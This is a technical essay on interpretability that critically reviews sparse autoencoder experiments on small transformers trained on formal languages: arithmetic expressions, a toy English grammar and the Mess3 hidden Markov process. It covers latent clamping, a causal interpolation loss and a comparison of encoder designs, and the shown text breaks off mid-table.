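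Neither happened. The four prompts that Menon and colleagues tabulate were missing 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions, and at all three settings the network generated exactly the missing number for each prompt. They conclude that the latent is only correlational.

Twelve completions can rule out only a large effect. If forcing the latent to $v_{\max}$ or $-v_{\max}$ changed the number of expressions one time in five, eight independent completions would still all have the right number about one time in six. The number of expressions is also a coarse measure, since the probability of ending the string could shift noticeably without changing that number.

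### What the null result rules out

The latent has little to change at the position where it is active. The correct next-token probabilities are the same for counters of 1 and 4, so a well-trained network can predict correctly there without distinguishing them.

The latent could matter one step later, because the string is complete if the counter was 1 and the next token is a digit. If the second block relied on reading "one missing" from the previous position, it would stop at the first digit when the latent is held at $v_{\max}$ and never stop when it is held at 0. The fourth prompt would then have ended at the first new digit, but the network went on to write all eight expressions. This is good evidence against this route, at least if the latent alone carries that information.

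The clamp range probably doesn't explain the lack of steering either. Holding the latent at 0 removes it completely, and every completion must pass through a counter of 1 because the counter never falls by more than one at a time. Holding it at $v_{\max}$ gives the second block the strongest signal the latent produced in the sample.

Larger steering values might still have an effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used a steering factor of 10 to measure how much latents in Google's Gemma 2 models affect the output. But in one of their examples, strong steering on a latent for the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" over and over. Such an effect would show that the direction can disturb the network, but not that the network uses it at ordinary strength.

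The protocol passes only the dictionary's reconstruction to the second block. A dictionary never reconstructs its input perfectly, and the counter might have survived in the part left out, but the second block has no access to that part.

### What it leaves open

Four explanations remain possible. One is that the latent only correlates with the count, and the second block ignores its direction. Arad and colleagues found that latents which reflect the input well rarely affect the output well, and that latents in the first half of the network mostly reflect the input. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and a counter that supports later computation might well score low on both too.

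Alternatively, other latents may carry the same information, so clamping one changes little. This explains the result of clamping at 0 more easily than the result of clamping at $v_{\max}$, where the remaining latents would have to outweigh a false signal.

Later layers of a network can also compensate for damage to earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that such repair makes it unclear whether a component with no visible effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Menon's network has only one block after the dictionary, so it has less room for repair than a large model.

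The remaining possibility is that the second block computes the count itself. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that one layer is enough to do this, and the reconstructed vectors presumably still identify each symbol, so the second block could add up the arguments again regardless of the latent's value.

A swap between two short strings would separate this last explanation from the others. After "bin1 dig3 dig7" the counter is 0 and the string must end. After "tern1 dig3 dig7" it is 1 and the string must go on. The last two tokens and the length are the same. Take the first block's output at the final position of one string and put it in place of the other's:

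- If the decision to stop moves with the vector, the second block uses a count that the first block has already made. One can then transplant the counter latent alone, and after it larger groups of latents, until the decision moves. The size of the group needed would show whether the latent was a bystander or one copy among several.
- If the decision doesn't move, the second block is working from the earlier positions.

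One could rank latents by the gradient of the output to choose the groups. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses this gradient to find the latents that drive a model's predictions. Recording the probability of ending the string over a range of clamp values would also help. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for such sweeps on the grounds that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion.

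In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) ran a sweep of this kind on one-layer networks that had learned the bracket shuffles probed by Tiwari and colleagues, in which each type of bracket balances separately. Singh trained a linear probe for the depth of one bracket type, took the main direction of its weights, and removed varying amounts of that direction, from none to all, from the final vectors. The share of strings predicted correctly at every position fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

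This doesn't contradict the Expr result. In a shuffle, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth of its type is above zero, so the final vector has to contain that information. Singh also passed the altered vectors only to the output layer, so the experiment shows that the output layer uses the direction, but it couldn't show whether later computation would have compensated for the change.

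The nearest equivalent in Expr is the last-token latent, because the network has to distinguish a counter of 0 from all other values to stop. Menon and colleagues do not report clamping this latent. Forcing it on mid-expression should end the string early, and holding the latent at 0 should make the network continue past the end. A null result from these tests would be much stronger evidence against the dictionary than the one they obtained.

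## A toy English grammar: parts of speech and a loss that rewards causal effect

In the bracket and arithmetic languages, the correct next-token probabilities hardly depend on the exact depth or count, so a latent could track either one accurately and still have little influence on the output. This can't explain weak effects in the English grammar that Menon and colleagues used, where a word's part of speech largely determines what can come next. A network that failed to track part of speech would soon produce ungrammatical sentences.

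### Sixty words and three kinds of phrase

The grammar produces sentences with a subject, a verb and an optional object:

- S → NP VP
- NP → Pro, or N, or NP Conj NP, or Adj N
- VP → V, or V NP, or VP Conj VP, or VP Adv

NP and VP stand for noun phrase and verb phrase. The other abbreviations are the six parts of speech: pronouns, nouns, conjunctions, adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Each has ten words, which makes a vocabulary of sixty. The grammar leaves out agreement, relative clauses and word endings. With ordinary English words filled in, one of its sentences looks like this:

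| Word | Part of speech | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | conjunction, verb |
| and | conjunction | noun, pronoun, adjective |
| dogs | noun | conjunction, verb |
| chase | verb | anything except a verb, or the end |
| small | adjective | noun |
| birds | noun | conjunction, adverb, or the end |
| quickly | adverb | conjunction, adverb, or the end |

### Latents for parts of speech

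Menon and colleagues list four latents for this grammar, whose correlations with their labels are 0.999 (adverb), 0.985 (adjective), 0.964 (verb) and 0.932 (conjunction). All four come from dictionaries with 1,024 latents and *k* = 128, the setting at which the TopK rule imposes almost no constraint. They write that TopK dictionaries contain latents for every part of speech, but their list of scored latents has none for nouns or pronouns.

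These scores are high, but the task is easy. Each word belongs to exactly one part of speech, so a lookup table with sixty entries would score perfectly. A linear probe could even read the part of speech from untrained word embeddings. Sixty random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so some direction exactly separates the ten adjectives from the other fifty words. The probe's success therefore wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned grammar.

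The latents do show a bit more than such a probe would. A dictionary trained on random embeddings would be more likely to give each word its own latent than to put ten unrelated vectors on one. If a single latent covers all ten adjectives, the trained network has probably made their vectors similar, as one would expect when words of the same class are interchangeable in the grammar. Hindupur and colleagues, who tried other dictionary designs on the same grammar, also saw the parts of speech form clusters in the activations. So the network has learned which words behave alike, and the dictionary reflects this, but neither fact requires the network to have used any context.

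### Subject or object

"Dogs" and "birds" in the example are both nouns, but a verb can follow only "dogs", because only "dogs" is part of the subject. Each sentence in this grammar has one subject phrase, which comes before the first verb, so every noun before that verb belongs to the subject and every later noun is an object. To tell them apart, the network needs only one bit of information, which is whether a verb has already occurred. One attention head can detect this by attending to earlier verbs, so the first block could in principle encode this bit in the vector that the dictionary receives.

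Conjunctions depend on context too. Before the first verb a conjunction must join noun phrases, and directly after a verb or an adverb it must join verb phrases. Menon and colleagues treat this as a simple dependence on what the conjunction joins, but after an object noun the preceding words don't determine what that is. "They chase birds and" could continue with "cats" or with "sleep". The generator has already chosen one structure, but a left-to-right predictor can only give each a probability, so at that point it should represent a belief over the two structures.

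No reported latent distinguishes subjects from objects or separates the two uses of a conjunction. Menon and colleagues searched for parts of speech by hand, so they could have missed a latent for "noun after the first verb". The conjunction latent's activations have a correlation of 0.932 with the label, which therefore accounts for about 87 per cent of their variance. Some of the remaining 13 per cent might depend on what the conjunction joins, and comparing the latent's average activation before and after the first verb would be a quick way to check.

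### Clamping the adjective latent

Menon and colleagues then clamped the adjective latent using the same protocol as for the arithmetic counter, except that they gave the network only the start-of-sequence marker and had it generate whole sentences. For each of the eleven clamp values, they plotted the share of each part of speech in the output and the share of grammatical sentences. None of these shares changed visibly. Clamping the verb, conjunction and adverb latents gave the same result.

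I find this null result more informative than the one for the counter. After an adjective, the network must put all its probability on nouns, so it must encode that the word was an adjective. The second block receives only the dictionary's reconstruction. If only the adjective latent carried that information, holding it at zero would make adjectives unrecognisable, and words other than nouns would start to follow them. Holding it at its maximum would make every word look like an adjective. The sentences stayed grammatical, so the second block must have got the part of speech from other latents.

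Up to 128 latents can be active at a position, which leaves room for many such copies, and some of them may identify individual words. The adjective latent may also contribute very little to the reconstruction. These dictionaries don't fix the length of a decoder column, so a latent can track adjectives almost perfectly while adding only a tiny vector. To check whether this happened, one could multiply the column's length by the latent's largest activation and compare the result with the length of a typical activation vector.

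### Why reconstruction may not be enough

Menon and colleagues see a precedent in the theorem about image autoencoders, which they also cite for the effect of training choices. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved it in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If two independent variables have the same bell-shaped distribution, for example, rotating the plane they span by 45 degrees gives a new pair with exactly the same distribution. Each new variable mixes both old ones, but no one can tell from the data which pair produced them. The theorem extends this to a very broad class of distributions. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. The choice of training objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Objective and regularisation strength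 together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed.

The theorem doesn't show that sparse autoencoders must fail. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that such structure could lead a model to the true factors in practice. Sparse dictionary training also builds in preferences for few active latents and a linear decoder. Parts of speech are not independent factors either, since a word that is a verb can't also be a noun. The weaker lesson for dictionaries is that their latents depend on the preferences built into their training, so one can try to build in a better one. Locatello and colleagues name temporal structure as a promising source of extra supervision, and Menon and colleagues took up that idea.

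### The causal loss

Earlier work on video had used pairs of nearby frames, which share most of their content, to guide an autoencoder towards the factors that change. Menon and colleagues treat the tokens of one sentence in the same way. They add a third term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}}$$

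Let $z$ be the vector of latent activations at a token, and let $g$ be everything that happens afterwards: the decoder, the transformer's second block and the output matrix. The result $g(z)$ is a list of logits, the raw scores that the network turns into next-token probabilities. The new term works like this:

1. For each token, find the token in the same sequence whose latent vector is nearest. Call the two vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$.
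2. Draw a number $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1, and mix the latents: $\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2$.
3. Run the mixture through $g$.
4. Run $z_1$ and $z_2$ through $g$ separately and mix their logits in the same proportion.
5. Penalise the squared difference between the two results.

In one line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \operatorname{MSE}\bigl(g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2),\; \lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\bigr)$$

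where MSE is the mean squared error. The intention is that a partial move from one token's latents to another's should move the output part of the way as well. Menon and colleagues chose the nearest neighbour to keep the change small, so that even a slight adjustment of the latents has an orderly effect. They decided against simply rewarding large effects, because this would weaken the incentive to keep different variables apart.

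For a numerical example, suppose that a single latent has the value 4 at one token and 0 at the other, and that the logit for "birds" is 8 at the first and 0 at the second. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the mixed latent is 1 and the mixed logit is 2. Now compare two networks that agree at both tokens:

- If the logit is twice the latent, the network outputs 2 for the mixture, and the penalty is 0.
- If the logit is half the square of the latent, the network outputs 0.5, and the penalty is (0.5 − 2)² = 2.25.

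So the term favours latents that affect the output linearly. It doesn't reward causal effect itself, because a latent that the second block ignores leaves the output constant, and a constant function has a penalty of zero. The reconstruction term has to make the dictionary keep the information that the second block needs. The new term can then influence which latents carry that information and how.

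The pairing also limits the term's training signal. An adjective's nearest neighbour will often be another adjective, if the sentence has one, and both predict a noun, so mixing them changes little. Most of the signal presumably comes from tokens with no close match in their sentence.

### What the new latents do

Dictionaries trained with the extra term had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Menon and colleagues predicted each latent's effect from the grammar. An adjective latent should make nouns more likely, and a verb latent should make verbs less likely, because anything except another verb can follow a verb. An adverb latent should favour conjunctions and further adverbs. Clamping the latents shifted the mix of parts of speech as predicted.

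The new dictionaries also split each part of speech across several latents. Menon and colleagues found 15 latents for adjectives, although the grammar has only ten adjectives, as well as 5 for verbs and 13 for adverbs. In their appendix, they clamp all the latents in a set to the same value, then do the same with random subsets as small as two. Clamping fifteen latents is a much larger intervention than clamping one, so for the larger sets, a fair comparison would clamp equally many latents of an ordinary dictionary or push the vector equally far in a random direction. However, in the main text, clamping a single adjective latent has the predicted effect, so the number of latents clamped can't fully explain the results.

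As soon as the mix of words changed noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. Menon and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of separating variables that are correlated in the data, and to reports that steering damages the output of large language models. I think their protocol explains much of the fall by itself, because they clamp the latent at every position, and then even an intervention that works as intended can break the grammar. If the clamp makes every word look like an adjective, a noun will follow every word, including other nouns, and this grammar never allows two nouns in a row. A verb latent that suppresses verbs everywhere leaves sentences without the verb they need, and an adverb latent that works from the start produces sentences that open with an adverb or a conjunction.

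Clamping the adjective latent at only one position would avoid the problem. After "they", the network should predict a verb or a conjunction. If clamping the latent there makes the network predict a noun instead, with sensible probabilities over the ten nouns, the latent has the effect its label implies. If the probabilities no longer make sense, the clamp has also damaged something else.

### Why only adjectives, verbs and adverbs?

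Nouns, pronouns and conjunctions are missing from the new latents, and Menon and colleagues offer an explanation. The causal term is zero whenever $g$ is linear, so it pushes the dictionary towards latents whose route to the output is as close to linear as possible. The second block has two main routes. Attention, which gathers information from other positions, is highly nonlinear. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, has only one nonlinear step, which is close to linear for large positive inputs. The decoder should therefore write mainly to directions that the MLP reads.

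Adjectives, verbs and adverbs suit that route because the parts of speech that may follow them are the same wherever they appear. The network can predict a noun after an adjective without using information from any other position. What may follow a noun, pronoun or conjunction depends on the rest of the sentence, so the network needs attention to predict it, and the causal term discourages latents whose effects pass through attention.

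This account needs a qualification, because only adjectives have a completely fixed prediction. After a verb, the permitted parts of speech stay the same but their probabilities vary, since verb phrases can sit inside larger verb phrases. Suppose a simplified grammar makes a verb phrase a lone verb with probability 0.75, and two verb phrases joined by a conjunction with probability 0.25. The sentence ends after the first verb with probability 0.75. It has exactly two verbs with probability 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.14, so if a conjunction follows the first verb, the chance of ending after the second is 0.14/0.25, or 0.56. A perfect predictor would therefore use earlier conjunctions even at a verb. This effect is smaller than the difference between a subject and an object, so the explanation can still hold as a claim about degree.

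Menon and colleagues also tested the MLP route directly. They clamped an adjective latent at its maximum, then let the change reach only one part of the second block at a time. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the resulting predictions with those of the normal run and the fully clamped run.

| Where the change enters | Divergence from normal run | Divergence from clamped run |
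|---|---|---|
| Direct path to the output | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention output | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| MLP output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| MLP, changing only what attention feeds it | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| MLP, changing only its direct input | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The MLP output reproduces nearly the whole effect of the clamp and the other two outputs reproduce almost none of it, which fits the explanation. But the MLP also receives input from attention, and the last two rows separate that input from the direct one. In the printed numbers, changing the input from attention produces nearly the full effect, while changing the direct input does almost nothing. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that the results match its expectations, since that would mean the direct input carries the effect.

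Perhaps someone swapped the two labels. If so, all five rows support the explanation. If the labels are correct, the adjective latent acts through the second block's attention after all, and the causal term did not steer the dictionary away from it. The code is public, so rerunning this measurement should show whether the labels were swapped.

The same explanation would apply to the other two languages, Dyck-2 and Expr, where dictionaries trained with the causal term had no latents that Menon and colleagues could interpret. To generate brackets or prefix expressions, a network has to keep a stack or a counter, which attention handles, and the vocabulary is so simple that the MLP has little to compute. Training with a loss that avoids attention would then produce no interpretable latents.

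For Dyck-2, this agrees with the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, where the second block's attention retrieved the type of the innermost open bracket. I'm less sure about Expr, because the ordinary dictionary found a latent for "one more expression" in the first block's output, so this information is available before the second block. The more likely obstacle is that the counter barely affects the next token until it reaches zero. A dictionary that reconstructs badly would also yield no readable latents, and reconstruction scores for the causal dictionaries on these two languages would help rule that out.

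Under this explanation, if the first block of the English network had already worked out whether a noun is a subject or an object, the second block could predict the next word using only the information at the noun's position, and the causal term would not discourage a latent for "object noun". The absence of such a latent suggests that the network works out the noun's role in the second block. A linear probe for the noun's role on the first block's output would test this, with an untrained copy of the network as the control.

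### Later work

No published study appears to have tested the interpolation loss on another grammar or on a large language model. IIIT Hyderabad's *Abhinav S Menon*, a summary of Menon's master's thesis from June 2025, repeats the claim that the change in training helps on the same formal grammars.

The most similar method comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, lists Menon's paper among the work closest to its own. They reserve a fifth of the latents for content that persists through a passage, such as its topic, and reward these latents for staying similar from one token to the next while differing between texts. On Google's Gemma 2 2B model, steering with these latents changed the content of the output while keeping it more coherent than steering with ordinary dictionaries did, on average over 30 latents. A language model graded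 the outputs, and the researchers checked its grades by hand. They compute their loss without running the rest of the network, so the result supports using neighbouring tokens as supervision but isn't evidence for or against the interpolation.

Their approach might suit the variable missing here, whether a verb has already occurred. That variable changes only once in a sentence, while the part of speech changes with almost every word, so a loss that favours slowly changing latents could isolate it.

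*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also includes the network's computation in the training objective. It trains one dictionary on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty that leaves each latent connected to only a few latents in the other dictionary. Because it covers only the MLP, it would have the same difficulty as the causal loss with anything that attention computes.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how similar a latent's effect on the logits is across contexts. For the English grammar, the answer would be known. A correct adjective latent should favour nouns everywhere. A correct noun latent should favour verbs early in the sentence and rule them out later, so an inconsistent effect would suggest that it works properly.

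## The same grammar under four dictionary designs

Menon and colleagues changed the training loss and kept the usual encoders. Hindupur and colleagues compared four encoders on the same English grammar, because they think the encoder determines which variables a latent can isolate. They tested ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold), and their own design, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder).

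### Where each latent can be active

A latent's receptive field is the set of activation vectors on which the latent is active. For a latent to stand for nouns and nothing else, its receptive field must contain every noun vector and no others. The encoder limits the shapes a receptive field can have.

A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. JumpReLU also zeroes activations below a threshold, which moves the boundary but keeps it flat.

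TopK makes the latents compete:

$$y_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } y_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Doubling $x$ doubles every $y_i$ and leaves their order unchanged. Whether a latent is active therefore depends only on the direction of $x$ from the origin, and the receptive field is made up of cones with their tips there. (With a pre-bias, the tips move to another point.)

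SpaDE gives each latent a prototype, which is a point $w_i$ in the activation space, and scores the latent by its squared distance from the input:

$$z = \operatorname{sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2$$

Sparsemax takes a list of scores and returns the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. If $M$ is the set of active latents and $y_i = -\lambda d_i$, then

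$$z_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; y_i - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} y_j + \frac{1}{|M|}\Bigr).$$

With prototypes at 0, 1 and 4 on a line and $\lambda = 1$, an input at 0.2 has squared distances of 0.04, 0.64 and 14.44. The first two latents are active, with an average score of −0.34, and the three activations are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With $\lambda = 2$, the activations would be 1, 0 and 0, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code. The number of active latents can also vary between inputs.

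With $\lambda = 1$, the middle latent is active only between 0 and about 2.67. A ReLU latent on a line can't do this, because it's active everywhere beyond some point. A prototype could therefore isolate a single middle value of the arithmetic counter.

An ordinary L1 penalty would have no effect on SpaDE, because its activations always sum to one. Hindupur and colleagues instead penalise $\sum_i z_i d_i$, which pulls the active prototypes towards the data. They also show that SpaDE is equivalent to a ReLU autoencoder whose weights and bias change between regions of the space.

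### A cluster that no half-space isolates

To show that these shapes matter, Hindupur and colleagues made a two-dimensional data set of six round clusters, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin at alternating distances of 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it. Any half-space that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one of its corners, so a ReLU latent that is active on a whole inner cluster must also be active on an outer one.

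ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 on both. The geometry would allow ReLU and JumpReLU a higher score on the inner cluster. The clusters are tight, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each direction, so a well-placed boundary can cover one inner and one outer cluster almost exactly, which would give a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A half-space covering three whole clusters would get 0.5. Training rewards reconstruction, so it won't necessarily find the boundary with the best F1.

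TopK did poorly on both clusters, even though cones should suit clusters that lie in different directions. The smallest $k$ in the experiment was 4, but two coordinates are enough to describe any point in a plane. Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK used two latents as coordinate axes for all the data, much like the trivial solution the bracket dictionaries could use with 128 active latents in 128 dimensions. With $k = 1$, TopK might well have isolated all six clusters.

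*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), the same group's shorter blog post about the work, claims that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the geometric limits of its encoder. The example supports a weaker claim, because ReLU latents do activate on the inner clusters, but also on others.

### A fixed budget for unequal clusters

A second artificial data set tests the effect of TopK's fixed number of active latents. It has five clusters, of dimension 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained at least 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, it needed $k = 8$. The other three designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, and at one setting SpaDE's number of active latents nearly matched each cluster's dimension.

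Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute feature splitting to the decoder, which gives each latent a single direction. They argue that a feature with two or more dimensions must then spread over several latents. SpaDE's more flexible encoder can adjust the number of latents to each cluster, but its decoder also gives each latent a single direction, so it still has to use several latents for a cluster that varies in several directions.

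### The grammar experiment

Hindupur and colleagues trained a new transformer on Menon's English grammar. Like Menon's model, it has two blocks and 128-dimensional activation vectors, but it has two attention heads per block instead of four. They padded the strings to 128 tokens and trained the model for 70,000 iterations. They trained the dictionaries, each with 256 latents, on the residual stream between the two blocks for 10,000 iterations.

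The comparison favours the older designs in one respect. Hindupur and colleagues tried a range of sparsity settings for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK and reported the best results, judged by the ten highest F1 scores for each part of speech. They fixed SpaDE's penalty in advance at a value that had worked on the artificial clusters.

They looked at four things:

- **Position of the clusters.** When they projected the activation vectors onto three dimensions, each part of speech formed a cluster, and SpaDE's prototypes were spread over these clusters.
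- **Dimensions.** The parts of speech need different numbers of dimensions to account for 99 per cent of their variance. TopK accordingly needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring the reconstruction error below 5 per cent of the variance.
- **F1 of the best latents.** SpaDE's best latents reached 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.
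- **Overlap.** In every design except SpaDE, some latents associated with different parts of speech were active on the same tokens.

Because the peaks differed, no single ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary contained the best latents for all parts of speech. On a real language model, nobody would have the labels needed to choose a sparsity for each part of speech.

The overlap may be less serious than it sounds. All four designs gave tokens from different parts of speech largely dissimilar codes. Overlap appeared only when Hindupur and colleagues compared latents by cosine similarity, which ignores how strongly a latent fires. The two measures may differ because some latents are barely active on both nouns and verbs. Such latents would count fully in the cosine comparison but hardly affect any token's code.

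Each part of speech has ten words, whose average vectors can differ in up to nine dimensions, and a word's position and the words before it can add more. The effective dimension therefore measures all the variation within a part of speech, and is only weak evidence of how many latents are needed to identify that part of speech. A TopK dictionary with a small $k$ could reconstruct nouns badly and still have one latent that is active on all nouns and nothing else.

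### Are the parts of speech linearly separable?

Hindupur and colleagues take the lower ReLU and JumpReLU scores as a sign that some parts of speech are less linearly separable than others. But a low score only shows that training did not find a half-space that isolates the part of speech. One may still exist. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the two-dimensional example, where the ReLU latents scored below what a half-space could achieve.

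Such half-spaces probably exist here. The inner clusters in the plane are hard to isolate because six clusters are crowded together. In five or more dimensions, six points in general position are the corners of a simplex, and a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the rest. The grammar has six parts of speech and the transformer has 128 dimensions, so crowding is much less likely to be the obstacle. This doesn't prove that the clusters are separable, because they have some width.

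Menon's nearly perfect TopK latent for adverbs supports the same conclusion. It came from a different transformer and a dictionary four times as wide, so width and sparsity may matter as much as the shape of the receptive field.

The scoring may widen the gap further. In the cluster experiments, Hindupur and colleagues counted a latent as active when its activation exceeded one millionth. If they did the same for the grammar, a ReLU latent that fires strongly on verbs and very faintly on everything else would score badly, even though a slightly higher cut-off would separate the verbs. Raising the cut-off moves the flat boundary without changing its direction, so the best F1 over all cut-offs would be a fairer test of what a half-space with that direction can separate.

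A linear probe for each part of speech would show whether the lower ReLU scores come from the shape of the encoder or from its training.

SpaDE would still be the better dictionary in practice if ordinary training rarely finds the right half-space. But the explanation affects what to change. If the shape is the problem, a new encoder makes sense. Otherwise, a better loss or a wider dictionary might be enough. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified account of how faults such as overlapping latents relate to the geometry of activations.

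### One perfect latent among several

An F1 of 1 rules out a dictionary whose latents each represent a single word. A latent for one of ten equally common adjectives would detect adjectives with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

A high F1 score doesn't show that a single latent encodes the part of speech, because F1 ignores activation size. Suppose one latent has the value 0.05 on every noun and 0 on all other words, while each of ten nouns also has its own latent with the value 0.95. The first latent gets a perfect F1 of 1 but contributes only a twentieth of the code for each noun. SpaDE's activations sum to one, so a latent's average activation on nouns is its share of their code. Reporting this share alongside F1 would show how concentrated the representation is.

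The spread of prototypes suggests that the code is not very concentrated. In their blog post, Hindupur and colleagues attribute SpaDE's success mainly to tiling the clusters, or covering each one with several prototypes. For a category such as "noun", unlike a continuous variable, tiling is harmless as long as one latent covers the whole cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that if the sparsity is too strong, SpaDE's latents may pick out special cases instead of general concepts. In the two-dimensional data, SpaDE appeared to divide one cluster into two. The grammar dictionary has 256 latents for a vocabulary of sixty words, enough to give each word four of its own. The designer doesn't set the degree of splitting directly, because the $\lambda$ that controls it is learned.

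Some of the splitting could be useful. Hindupur and colleagues report that SpaDE's codes distinguish where in a sentence a part of speech occurs, while the other designs represent each part of speech more uniformly. Such codes might distinguish subject nouns from object nouns, a distinction nobody found in Menon's dictionaries.

They might also reflect only position. The transformer code used here, nanoGPT, adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and a dictionary based on distance would respond to that vector. Comparing nouns at the same position would separate the two explanations. In "they and dogs chase", the third word is a subject, and in "they chase birds" it's an object. If different SpaDE latents are active on "dogs" and "birds", and the same holds when the nouns are swapped, the dictionary has picked up the grammatical role.

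### Variables that cut across the clusters

Parts of speech are mutually exclusive, which suits a design built on prototypes. Hindupur and colleagues note that they tested only concepts of this kind and that overlapping concepts may behave differently.

Whether a verb has already occurred is an overlapping variable, since it can be true or false for a noun, a pronoun or a conjunction. Suppose the network stores it by adding the same vector to every token after the first verb. A single ReLU latent could then detect it with one flat boundary, whatever the part of speech. SpaDE would tend to use separate prototypes for nouns before the verb, nouns after it, pronouns before it and so on. The number of prototypes grows quickly with the number of such variables. Three independent yes-or-no properties, each stored along its own axis, put the data at the eight corners of a cube. Three ReLU latents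 are enough to detect them, but a dictionary with its prototypes on the data would need eight.

The overlap measure has the same bias. A latent for "after the first verb" would be active on nouns, pronouns and conjunctions, so it would count as mixing parts of speech even though it tracks a real variable of the grammar. A dictionary can therefore score well on this measure by having latents only for parts of speech.

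*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) also builds an autoencoder on sparsemax, and criticizes penalty-based designs for depending on a carefully tuned coefficient. The autoencoder's activations presumably sum to one, as SpaDE's do, so it would be worth testing on overlapping variables too. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the four-way comparison on this grammar or another formal language.

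### A causal test for SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues do not report clamping any latents on the grammar. They measure reconstruction error but do not check whether the transformer still generates grammatical sentences from the reconstructions. The missing clamping test matters because Menon's adjective latent also tracked adjectives closely, yet clamping it had no visible effect.

SpaDE would allow a cleaner version of that experiment. Because its activations sum to one, setting an adjective latent to 1 forces all the others to 0. The reconstruction is then that latent's decoder column, apart from any bias, and should lie close to real adjective vectors. One could make this change only at the word "they" and check whether the network predicts a noun next.

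If the prediction didn't change, the explanation couldn't be that other latents still carried the original part of speech, as they may have done in Menon's experiment. A change would show that the prototype works as an adjective, but not that the network reads part of speech separately from the other information in the vector, because the intervention replaces everything the vector contained about "they", including its position and context.

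## The three-state Mess3 process: what a dictionary does to a belief state

Parts of speech and counter values are discrete, so a dictionary could in principle give each its own latent. But the belief state of a hidden Markov process varies continuously. With three hidden states, it is a point in a triangle, which a dictionary has to express with a few active latents. The standard example is Mess3, which Marzen and Crutchfield studied in 2017 and Shai and colleagues later used to train a transformer.

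### The process and its updates

Mess3 has three tokens, A, B and C, and three hidden states. Each state prefers a different token, so the states can share the tokens' names. Two things happen at every step:

1. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 for each.
2. The state it is now in emits its own token with probability 0.85 or one of the other two, with probability 0.075 for each.

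*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole family of such processes with two parameters. Here $x = 0.05$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state, and $\alpha = 0.85$ is the probability of emitting the preferred token. Multiplying the transition and emission probabilities gives the entries of the matrices that Shai and colleagues print. A process in state A stays there and emits token A with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. A process in state B moves to state A and emits token A with probability 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425, and stays in state B but emits token A with probability 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.0675.

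Because the three states behave alike, Bayes' rule takes a simple form. For each state $i$, with current probability $b_i$, compute

$$(0.85\, b_i + 0.05) \times \begin{cases} 0.85 & \text{if the new token is } i \\ 0.075 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and divide the three results by their sum. The first factor allows for a possible change of state. Its 0.85 is $1 - 3x$, which equals $\alpha$ only by coincidence. The second factor weighs the evidence from the new token.

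From a uniform start, the belief after token A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, applying the first factor gives (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375), and applying the second gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). Dividing by the sum gives the belief for AB below.

| Tokens so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
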